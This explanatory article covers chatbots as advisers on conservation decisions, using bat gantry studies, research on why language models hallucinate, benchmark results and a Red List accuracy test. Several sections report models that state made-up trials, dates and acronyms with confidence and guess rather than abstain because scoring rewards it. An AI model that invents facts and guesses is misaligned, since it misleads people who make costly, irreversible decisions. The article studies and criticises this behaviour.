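# General-purpose chatbots as advisers on high-stakes, evidence-based decisions: invented facts, misinformation, inherited bias and safeguards

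## What does it mean to use a chatbot for an evidence-based decision?

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, takes questions on any subject and replies in fluent prose. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then tune to follow instructions. Conservation managers, policy staff and clinicians, who have to base their decisions on evidence, increasingly ask chatbots questions as they might ask a well-read colleague.

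A decision is evidence-based when someone has looked for studies that test the available options and weighed their findings alongside experience and local knowledge. A chatbot makes the search very quick. Whether the decision is still evidence-based depends on how accurately the chatbot's answer reflects the studies, which the user often can't judge from the answer alone.

### Evidence in conservation

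In conservation, an "action" (or "intervention") is anything a manager does to help wildlife, such as putting up nest boxes or fencing a river bank. To know whether an action works, we have to estimate what would have happened without it. Staples (2026), in *Are we getting better at knowing what actually works in conservation?*, ranks study designs by how well they do this. The weakest design measures an outcome only after the action, with no comparison. A before-after study adds a baseline but has no untreated site, so it can't separate the action's effect from other changes over the same period. A control-impact study compares treated and untreated sites, but only after the action, and the sites may have differed from the start. The most reliable designs combine the before-after and treated-untreated comparisons or assign the treatment at random.

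Staples and colleagues sorted more than 8,500 conservation studies by study design. After-only studies fell from 74% in 1970 to 33% in 2023, and randomised trials now make up around 15%. Studies of animals still often use the weaker designs, because a wide-ranging animal is much harder to assign to a treatment group than a patch of soil.

Single studies can mislead, so researchers also produce evidence syntheses, which are structured summaries of all the studies relevant to a question. The idea came from medicine. The book chapter *Generating, collating and using evidence for conservation* (2020) gives the example of cot death. Until the 1990s, doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. A systematic review of studies already available in the 1970s could have saved an estimated 60,000 lives.

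Systematic reviews cost a lot, and conservation has little money. Researchers at the Conservation Evidence database in Cambridge use a cheaper method. They list every action that might benefit a group of species or a habitat, collect the studies that test each one, and summarise them in plain language. Experts then score the actions for effectiveness, certainty of the evidence and harms. The database is free to use. According to Conservation Evidence's *Catalogue of Evidence Resources*, it covers published and some unpublished literature in seventeen languages. At the latest count, it held 4,120 actions and 9,550 summarised studies (Conservation Evidence, 2026).

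The list includes actions whether or not there is evidence that they work. The team's first volume on bats, from 2013, covered 78 actions. The researchers found no tests of 48 of them and too little evidence to judge another 12. Of the other 18, 14 had some proven value.

### The bat gantry

Suppose a road planner's new bypass will cut through hedgerows that bats follow at night between their roosts and feeding grounds. European and national laws protect bats, so the planner has to take steps to help them. One option is a bat gantry, which has a pylon on either side of the road and pairs of wires strung between them 6 to 9 metres up, with plastic spheres along the wires. Bats find their way by echo, and designers assumed they would follow the wires as they had followed the hedgerows, safely above the traffic. The planner asks a chatbot whether bat gantries help bats cross roads safely.

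Berthinussen and Altringham (2012) published the first quantitative answer in *Do Bat Gantries and Underpasses Help Bats Cross Roads Safely?*, which tested four gantries in northern England. Observers with bat detectors stood on both verges for 90 minutes per survey, with ten surveys at three of the sites and five at the other. They recorded each bat's height and distance from the wires. Any bat below 5 metres counted as unsafe, because heavy goods vehicles in the UK stand up to 4.9 metres high. A bat counted as using the gantry if it crossed above 5 metres and was within 2 metres of the wires under a strict definition, or within 5 metres under a looser one.

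| Road | Bats crossing over the road | Used gantry (within 2 m) | Used gantry (within 5 m) | Crossed at traffic height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A590 | 104 | 11 | 31 | 43 |
| A595 | 96 | 1 | 6 | 81 |
| A66 | 1,078 | 24 | 100 | 751 |
| A69 | 65 | 5 | 27 | 10 |

The A66 figures also include the bats' old flight route, 10 to 15 metres from the gantry. Bats were still crossing there nearly nine years after the road opened, mostly at traffic height. The gantry did best at the A69, where more bats used it, on the loose definition, than flew in the path of vehicles. But of the 55 bats (out of 65) that crossed there at a safe height, only five kept within 2 metres of the wires. Across the sites, bats crossed higher where the grass banks beside the road were higher, so the banks may explain crossing height better than the wires do.

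The study also distinguished between the use of a crossing structure and its effectiveness, which earlier reports had failed to do. Surveyors had often called a structure a success if they saw some bats near it, without counting the bats that still flew low across the road.

Two more tests followed, and Conservation Evidence's *Install bat gantries or bat bridges as road/railway crossing structures for bats* summarises all three. In 2014 the Leeds researchers watched two gantries of a different, wire-mesh design. One bat in 35 used the first, and none used the second. In France in 2016, 97 of 180 bats crossed at a temporary gantry on a road still under construction, but the researchers did not report how high the bats flew, which a planner needs to know. The database rates gantries "Unlikely to be beneficial". An earlier assessment, in *Threat: Transportation and service corridors*, used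 the two British studies and gave gantries 2% for effectiveness with 40% certainty. A good answer to the planner would convey both the poor score and the thin evidence behind it.

However, Claireau, Kerbiriou and colleagues reach the conclusion stated in the title of their paper, *Bat Overpasses Help Bats to Cross Roads Safely*, which is not among the database's three. "Overpass" is a broader term than "gantry", so a reader has to check what kind of structure a study tested before comparing it with the British counts. A reader in a hurry, or a chatbot working from titles, could easily skip that check.

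Underpasses can be a better option. At one on the A590, built where bats already followed a lane, 864 of 904 bats went under the road. Conservation Evidence's *Install underpasses or culverts as road/railway crossing structures for bats* draws on eight studies and rates the action "Likely to be beneficial".

### Why people decide without the evidence

Britain kept building the gantries despite the bad results. According to the 2020 chapter, whose writers include the researchers who tested the gantries, the country had spent about £1 million on them by 2017. Six wire-mesh gantries went up in Norfolk in 2014, two years after the first study, at a reported cost of £350,000. The planning probably predated that study, but nobody changed the plans. By 2018 contractors in Norfolk were building seven more, for over £1 million.

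The chapter's explanation is mostly about incentives. Road building is complicated, and an off-the-shelf measure that an expert will vouch for satisfies the law and keeps the project on schedule. Ecological consultants depend on contracts from developers, who often have no duty to show that a measure worked. Time also matters, because even when summaries are free, somebody has to find them, read them and know enough science to tell a count from an anecdote.

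Conservationists are only slowly getting into the habit of using evidence. *Conservation is becoming more evidence-based* (Christie, 2026) searched about 162,000 conservation and environmental job adverts from 2002 to 2025 and found that mentions of evidence use rose quickly, but only a small share of recent adverts contained any. A tool that reads the literature on demand obviously appeals to people who don't yet have this habit.

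It also carries risks, because many of these decisions are high-stakes. Money spent on a useless gantry can't be spent on an underpass. Some losses are permanent or nearly so. Bats breed slowly, so a colony that keeps losing adults to traffic struggles to replace them. Other decisions, such as closing a fishing ground or fencing off pasture, affect the people who live nearby. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* asks anyone using AI in conservation, including LLMs, to evaluate its impacts on people and to seek meaningful consent.

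The hardest part of using a chatbot for such a decision is finding out whether its advice was wrong. A programmer who takes bad advice will often see the program fail the same day. But a bat population can keep shrinking for years after a road opens, a delay that ecologists call extinction debt. Many road schemes have no monitoring plan that could detect the decline, and counts from before construction are rarely good enough for comparison, so the planner may never learn that the advice was wrong.

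### How many conservation staff use chatbots

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of conservation staff. The closest thing is a questionnaire that OCTO, an ocean-conservation network, sent to its mailing lists in November 2025. *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in ocean conservation and management* (Carr, 2026) reports 173 replies and reproduces 97 accounts of how people use AI. Respondents volunteered, and some were describing software that counts whales in satellite images, not chatbots, so the numbers don't give a rate of chatbot use. The accounts still show how some people use AI. One person runs "many random questions through AI to get a basic understanding of a situation". Another gets help finding the laws that apply to marine protected areas. A third drafts work plans with ChatGPT on a home computer because the state's IT agency has not approved AI on its own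 systems.

Surveys of related professions give a few firmer figures, though all from small samples. For *Artificial Intelligence on Impact Assessment*, Poletto (2025) sent a questionnaire to 67 people in Brazil who prepare or review environmental impact assessments. Of the 42 who answered, 30 had used AI tools and 15 were using them at work, most commonly to search for information. Two others had stopped using them at work, citing inaccurate results. The trade outlet Trellis polled 195 sustainability professionals and found that 78% used AI in their daily work. CIEEM's *State of the Profession Survey* (2025), which covers ecologists in the UK and Ireland, found that AI and machine learning were among the areas members most often expected to become involved in, and also among those they felt less confident about.

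Taken together, these suggest that the practice is common and mostly informal. They can't say how often a chatbot's answer settles a decision.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers build the model in two stages. In the first, they feed the network passages of text, have it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right continuation more likely. Mammides, Gu and colleagues, in *Emerging Applications of Large Language Models in Ecology and Conservation Science*, call this self-supervised learning, because the text itself supplies the correct answer and nobody has to label it. By the end the network can reproduce grammar, style and many facts, but it does not store a copy of each text. If the 2012 gantry paper was in the training text, it remains only as tiny adjustments spread across the weights, mixed with those from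 the brochures and planning documents on the same subject.

The second stage of training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement techniques, often using human ratings. People compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A rater who knows nothing about the subject may well prefer the tidier and more confident of two answers.

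When the planner's question arrives, the model calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. If the model is given only the question, it answers from memory, which studies call "closed book". Christie, in *AI Assistants to Transform Conservation*, compares this to sitting an exam without having studied the textbook.

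The product may instead start by searching the web or a database for relevant documents. It adds the passages it finds to the question, and the model receives both before writing its reply. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model still composes the reply one fragment at a time, so it can misread or ignore the passages, but it now has a text to draw on. Because of this difference, researchers who tested ten models on the Conservation Evidence database warned against relying on a general chatbot for evidence-based answers (reported by University of Cambridge, 2025).

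### Three ways to get the gantry question wrong

Suppose the chatbot recommends a gantry and cites a before-and-after trial on a Scottish dual carriageway, giving authors, a journal and a figure of 80% safe crossings, but nobody ever ran the trial. This is a hallucination, a plausible but false statement that the model presents as fact. The planner can catch this one by searching for the paper.

A chatbot can also mislead when every document it cites is real. It might cite official British guidance from 2001, which assumed that bats would find and use new crossing points, and conclude that gantries work, although the 2012 and 2014 counts have since undercut that claim. This is misinformation, which means false or misleading information that reaches the user, whether the model invented it (hallucination) or copied it from a source. Looking up the reference won't expose a copied error, because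 the reference exists, so the planner also has to ask whether anyone has tested the claim since.

Finally, suppose the planner works in Kenya. The chatbot correctly advises against a gantry and recommends an underpass on a known flight route. The three gantry studies in the database come from Britain and France, and the four underpass studies in the 2013 bat volume come from Germany, Ireland and the UK. Their results don't show what a Kenyan species would do. Even within one Bavarian forest, a species of dense woodland crossed the motorway only by the underpass, while a species of open country more often flew over the road.

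Advice that treats well-studied places as the norm shows inherited bias, a systematic skew that comes from the training text or from the ratings used in tuning. The skew begins in the research. Staples finds the strongest study designs concentrated in North America, Western Europe and Australasia, with very few in much of Africa, and Conservation Evidence's *We have enough evidence to tackle the most prevalent threats* (2026) cautions that actions tested against the effects of farming in Europe may not transfer to African species and conditions. A person reading the database would face the same gap but would see a map of the study locations. The chatbot's paragraph may leave the locations out, and a fact-checker could still find every statement in it correct.

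## Why do chatbots state false things with confidence?

The invented Scottish trial is the strangest of the planner's three bad answers because nobody had written the falsehood down for the model to copy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how such statements can arise even when the training text contains no errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

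Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that learning to predict text makes a model produce some falsehoods, and that the scoring methods developers then use give them little reason to correct this. *Nature* published a revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

### Why learning to predict text produces errors

The first stage of training aims to make a model match the range and proportions of ordinary language. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does this reasonably well will produce falsehoods about anything it has no way to learn. A model could avoid all errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, or by only repeating sentences from a flawless training text, but it would then fail to match ordinary language.

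To prove it, they turn the writer into a judge. Imagine a quiz, which they call "Is-It-Valid", made up half of true texts from the training material and half of plausible falsehoods picked at random. For each item, we look up how likely the model is to write that text itself. If the probability is above a cut-off, we take the model's verdict to be "valid", and otherwise "error". The model's rate of false statements then has a floor:

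err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that contains an error.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items that the model gets wrong when we use it as a judge.
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. The bars mean "the number of", so |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones. The cut-off in the quiz is 1/|E|.
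- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts above the cut-off: δ is the gap between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text.

The doubling comes from the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. If it accepts a falsehood, the model writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. The same falsehood appears in the quiz with a probability of only half of 1/|E|, because falsehoods make up half the quiz. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to the judge's error rate on the quiz.

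Suppose the judge rejects true texts that make up 30% of the training material, and therefore 15% of the quiz. A well-calibrated model also puts about 30% of its output below the cut-off. Nearly all of that output is false, because each true text below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are far fewer true texts than falsehoods.

For birthdays, the terms we subtract are small. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point even if "I don't know" counts as a second valid reply. If the judge got 20% of the quiz wrong, a well-calibrated model would write falsehoods at least 39% of the time. In this sense, writing valid text is at least as hard as judging it. Models rarely misspell words because a network can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern to learn.

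The argument depends on δ, the model's calibration error, being small. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The usual training objective pushes a model towards similar calibration, because whenever δ is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better. But readers of a chatbot's answer don't see these probabilities, so a date with a 1-in-365 chance of being right can be stated as flatly as one that is almost certain.

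### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues link a model's expected error rate to the "singleton rate", the share of training examples that give a fact found nowhere else in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

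This claim is about birthdays missing from the training text, not about the model forgetting a fifth of those it saw once. The reasoning resembles an ecologist's. Suppose a moth trap holds 100 moths and 20 of them are the only one of their species. About one in five of the next moths caught will probably belong to a species not yet in the trap. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the population frequencies of species. Similarly, a high share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text implies that many others never appeared there at all. The model cannot work those out, but sentences about birthdays usually end in a date, and a calibrated model supplies dates about as often as its training text did.

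The full result has some deductions. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the floor is close to the best that such a model can do. They add that a later experiment by Miao and Kearns largely bore out the relationship.

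### An action with a single study

The French count of 97 bats at a temporary gantry is like a birthday, because no one could deduce it from other facts about bats or wires. A model might well have failed to store the count if only one text in its training material gave it. It would have nothing to store about a similar trial if the journal that published it was never in the training material. If asked for a figure in either case, the model could still write a plausible one.

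But the analogy with birthdays is loose. A study's findings rarely appear only once in the training data, because an abstract, a database summary and later papers may all repeat them. Whether an action works is also not arbitrary, so a model can draw on results for similar structures and species. This sometimes helps, but it can also mislead, as reasoning from hedgerows misled the gantries' designers.

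The mathematics also fits these verdicts poorly. If the possible verdicts are "works", "doesn't work" and "mixed results", each question has two wrong answers, so the term 2/|E| equals 1 and cancels the floor. The theorem gives a useful floor for the details of a study, such as its counts, dates, places and authors, because these have many possible wrong values. It also needs a very large N. With 100 million training examples, the square-root term lowers the floor by about 1.5 percentage points. If the training examples were the 9,550 studies in the Conservation Evidence database, it would lower the floor by 92 points.

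So nobody can use this theorem to work out an error rate for conservation, let alone the chance that one particular answer is wrong. It does give the planner good reason to be more suspicious of a precise figure from an obscure trial than of a general statement found in every textbook. Invented references are harder to explain this way, since most published works are mentioned several times. Kalai and colleagues suspect that models invent them because a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

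### Why tuning leaves the fault in place

All this applies to the model after the first stage of training. Tuning then removes many errors, especially popular misconceptions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, but still does so. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what "PGGB" stands for. Each made up a different expansion, and none answered that it didn't know.

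One explanation is the way language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right therefore has a slightly higher expected score than "I don't know". Students graded this way also guess when they don't know the answer. Only a full answer earns the point, so a model scores better on average by guessing "30 September" than by saying "some time in autumn", even when the vaguer answer is the honest one.

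Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests of language models, covering subjects from graduate-level science to software repair. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, that answer might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while an answer rated fair despite factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

Results from two OpenAI models show how the scoring can mislead. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows right answers minus wrong ones.

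| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, but it also gave well over three times as many false answers. A developer who chooses training data, methods and finished models by accuracy will tend to favour models that guess. Adding a separate test for hallucination does little to change that if the main tests all reward guessing.

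### What a penalty for errors changes

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is old, and some national exams already use it: take marks off for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2, and the *Nature* version has it right.)

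Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Answering then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better by not answering. With an 80% chance, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better. The two options score the same on average when the chance of being right is t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score at 60% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
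|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm it could do. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong guess about a crossing structure could waste hundreds of thousands of pounds and lead to the loss of a bat colony. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the penalty stated in each test question, an approach they call an "open rubric". A good model would then guess when the instructions invite guessing and give no answer when the penalty for errors is high.

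They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers don't match. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy for every model, from 49% to 36% in Grok 4's case, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. Under the open rubric, it raised every model's score, whatever the penalty.

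Telling the models about the penalty made them abstain more, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A planner who types "only answer if you are at least 90% sure" should expect the chatbot to abstain somewhat more often, but can't rely on it to meet that threshold.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

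Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that any model a computer can run will inevitably give some false answers. Their main proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that they contradict model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. They add that some problems have no general method of solution, and that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts.

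Kalai and colleagues disagree. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. The two groups define hallucination differently. Mohsin and colleagues count any reply that differs from the correct answer, including an admission of ignorance. Their proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a weaker claim than that every model must state falsehoods. For someone about to spend public money, a chatbot that often says "I don't know" is inconvenient but less dangerous than one that makes up a trial.

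The part of the argument about exams has weaker support than the part about prediction. The explanation based on incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is a survey of tests and a few comparisons. No experiment has trained the same large model under both scoring systems to measure how much guessing falls. The argument also comes largely from employees of a developer and puts much of the blame on other people's tests, although developers choose which scores to pursue and could always have penalised errors in their own training.

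Real advice doesn't always fit the categories of right, wrong and no answer. The best reply to the planner's question is something like "probably not, based on two small British studies". Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are crude and that tests should also reward appropriate hedging. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

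### What happens inside a model that answers anyway

Even if scoring taught models to guess, they might still carry some internal trace of not knowing an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for one in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026). They gave answerable and unanswerable questions to ten fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights each. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. The planner's equivalent would be to ask what share of Kenyan bats use a gantry when nobody has counted.

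Just before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible opening. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among openings that begin an answer ("According to…") and subtracted the highest score among those that begin an admission of ignorance ("Insufficient evidence…"). In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or admitted ignorance.

The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But the models leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

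The researchers then identified which parts of the network produced the margin. A network processes text in a series of layers, and each layer adds its contribution to a running total. In every model, a small group of components, typically about 5% of them, had the most influence on whether the model answered or abstained. The components that pushed towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted late and were often too weak to reverse the accumulated total.

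To test the roles of the two groups, Nguyen and colleagues amplified each one. Amplifying the components that favour an answer by a factor of ten almost eliminated needless abstentions. Amplifying the components that favour abstention helped at first, but even at a thousand times their normal strength the models still answered some unanswerable questions, so these components promote abstention but can't ensure it on their own. The team also trained a small program to read both groups' signals, and it made better decisions about when to abstain than the models did, so the signals contained some information about the models' ignorance that the models weren't using.

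This fits the account of Kalai and colleagues but does not prove it, because Nguyen and colleagues did not study how training produced the pattern. They confirmed parts of the pattern on two models, with 27 and 35 billion weights, but not on the largest commercial systems. They also did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as whether the British gantries worked.

### How often current models guess

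*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that exposes guessing, designed for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test consists of hard factual questions in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering, which the model has to answer from memory. Conservation is not a separate category, so the results apply to it only roughly.

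The test yields three numbers. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered.

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, running at its highest setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between these two figures means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

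Of every 100 questions, the model gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and gives no full answer to 9. The 57% rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it did not get right. So when the model doesn't know the answer, it gives a false one more often than not. Among all its full answers, about one in eight is wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The published summary doesn't give its accuracy, but the net scores imply a limit. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can score no higher than that. With a 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy can't be above about 66%. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore gets fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.2, but it answers at most about 4 in 100 questions wrongly.

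Which model is the better adviser depends on how serious an error is. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, and the models answered as before, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would beat it with an accuracy of only 50%. At a penalty of 9 points, Claude Fable 5.2 would score −29, which is worse than a model that never answered.

The most accurate model may not be the best at declining to answer when it lacks a fact, because these are separate abilities. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate. A model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it fails to answer correctly, so two models' rates are based on different sets of questions. For a very accurate model, these are likely to be the most obscure questions.

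A low hallucination rate can even mean that a model knows very little. In June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model can score this low by declining to answer nearly everything, which makes it safe but of little use. Anyone choosing a chatbot therefore has to look at accuracy and hallucination rate together. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes both in the company's general ranking of models, where accuracy makes up 10% of the total score and avoiding hallucination 5%, so a wrong guess lowers a model's score on at least one mainstream leaderboard.

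Scores from the original test and v1.1 aren't directly comparable. The original had 6,000 questions. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000, and Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models therefore score lower on the new version even though they haven't got worse. GPT-5.5's 57% accuracy in April and Claude Fable 5.2's 79% in December come from different versions, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

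But the change of questions is unlikely to explain every difference. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first for accuracy on the original test. According to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, its hallucination rate was 88%. A year later, a Google model has a rate of 4% on the newer test, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing when they choose to.

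## How accurate are chatbots on conservation questions when they answer from memory?

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong about bats. The largest test in conservation, *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025), asked five models about 21,955 species and checked their answers against the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk. The models were very good at placing a species in its family but poor on where it lives, what threatens it and how close it is to extinction, which a conservation manager is more likely to need to know.

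### The Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) runs the Red List. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026) describes it as the most widely used global system for assessing extinction risk. By March 2025 it covered over 169,000 species, or about 2% of the estimated 8 million on Earth. Assessors put each species into one of these categories:

- Extinct, or Extinct in the Wild
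- Critically Endangered, Endangered or Vulnerable, which together count as "threatened"
- Near Threatened or Least Concern
- Data Deficient, if they know too little to judge

A further label, Not Evaluated, covers species that nobody has assessed.

Numerical thresholds separate the threatened categories. Under one criterion, a species can qualify as Vulnerable if its numbers have fallen by at least 30% over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The threshold is 50% for Endangered and 80% for Critically Endangered. Other criteria use range size or the number of mature individuals. Each assessment also records the countries where the species lives and the threats to it, which the IUCN sorts into 12 broad types such as pollution or agriculture. Assessing a major group of species often takes two to five years.

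### Five models and four tasks

In August 2025 Uryu tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and two models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All five answered from memory, because Uryu switched off Grok's web search. Uryu left out "reasoning" models such as o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The IUCN had assessed the species in 2022 or 2023. Nearly half were vertebrates and 45% were plants. There were only 1,353 invertebrates and 224 fungi.

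For taxonomy, the model chose a species' classification (kingdom down to family) from several options. The wrong options were closely related groups in one version and random ones in the other. For conservation status, the model had to reply with a category code, or "null" if it couldn't tell. For distribution, it had to give every country where the species occurs, using names from an approved list. For threats, it had to pick all that apply from the 12 types.

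| Task | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, related options | 91.8% | GPT-4.1, 96.9% |
| Taxonomy, random options | 98.0% | GPT-4.1, 99.5% |
| Threats | 46.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 47.5% |
| Distribution | 45.6% | GPT-4.1, 53.4% |
| Conservation status | 27.2% | GPT-4.1, 42.8% |

The two versions of the taxonomy task average 94.9%.

The scores for threats and distribution give credit for partly correct lists, and the models do much worse on Uryu's stricter measures, precision and recall. For countries, precision (the share of listed items that are right) averaged 23.4%, so about 77% of the countries in a typical answer were wrong. Recall (the share of right items that were listed) averaged 20.5%, so the models also missed about four-fifths of the countries where a species lives. The lists mostly contained the wrong countries. Uryu describes this as over-prediction, but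 recall would have been high if the lists had simply been too long.

Only 0.2% of answers about threats matched the Red List exactly, and the models added about 1.7 false threats per species. Uryu also reports that 90.3% of answers contained at least one correct threat, and that precision was 4.2%. The last two figures can't both be right if the answers were marked the same way. There are only 12 threat types, so an answer with one correct threat has a precision of at least one in twelve. If 90.3% of answers meet that minimum, average precision must be at least 7.5%. Uryu's method allows for both strict matching and matching by meaning, and the published results may mix the two. Naming one correct threat is also fairly easy, since farming alone affects a great many species.

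Accuracy also depended on the kind of organism. On taxonomy, the models scored 95.6% for vertebrates and 89.1% for invertebrates. The gaps were larger on the harder tasks. On conservation status, the models scored 35% for vertebrates and 19.3% for plants. On distribution, they scored 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi.

Uryu sees a bias towards charismatic vertebrates, and the models gave the right conservation status for 50.8% of mammals but only 33.5% of amphibians. They were more accurate about amphibians than mammals on both taxonomy and distribution, though. Uryu suggests that many amphibians have small, well-defined ranges, which are easier to learn. A species' taxonomic group explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy, after allowing for the task and the model.

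### Would "Least Concern" every time have done better?

The models' average score was 27.2%. According to Uryu, picking a category at random would score 10%, and always giving the most common category would score 32.2%. Uryu writes that the models beat all these baselines, but their average is below 32.2%.

Uryu doesn't name the most common category, but it is probably Least Concern, the largest on the Red List as a whole. If so, a program that answered "Least Concern" to every question would have been right more often than the average model, though clearly less often than GPT-4.1. The other four models averaged 23.3%, and the spread of scores Uryu reports suggests that none of them reached 32.2%.

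The "Least Concern" program would be a poor adviser because it would never identify a threatened species. The models gave the right category for 20.8% of Critically Endangered species, 18.2% of Endangered ones and 24.4% of Vulnerable ones. Their answers were often close, on average about one step from the correct category. But even a one-step error can matter, as in the 2,862 cases where a model described an Endangered species as Vulnerable. A manager who relied on that answer to rank species for funding would put the species too low.

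Many of the answers scored as wrong may also have been abstentions. Uryu counts a "null" answer as wrong but doesn't report how many there were. Uryu gives those 2,862 cases as 21.2% of all misclassifications, which implies a total of about 13,500. But if 72.8% of 109,755 answers were wrong, there should be nearly 80,000. Null answers could account for much of the difference, and so could answers of "Data Deficient", which has no natural place on a scale from safe to extinct. So the planner can't tell from this test how often the models admitted ignorance and how often they made up a status.

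### Is this a limit of the architecture?

Uryu concludes that language models are good at retrieving knowledge but poor at ecological reasoning, and that this reflects "inherent architectural constraints" as well as gaps in data. Uryu's evidence is that all five models showed the same pattern and that examples in the prompt did not remove it. Uryu also takes the models' confusion of neighbouring categories as a sign that they can't apply numerical thresholds. If Uryu is right, newer models of the same type are unlikely to do much better.

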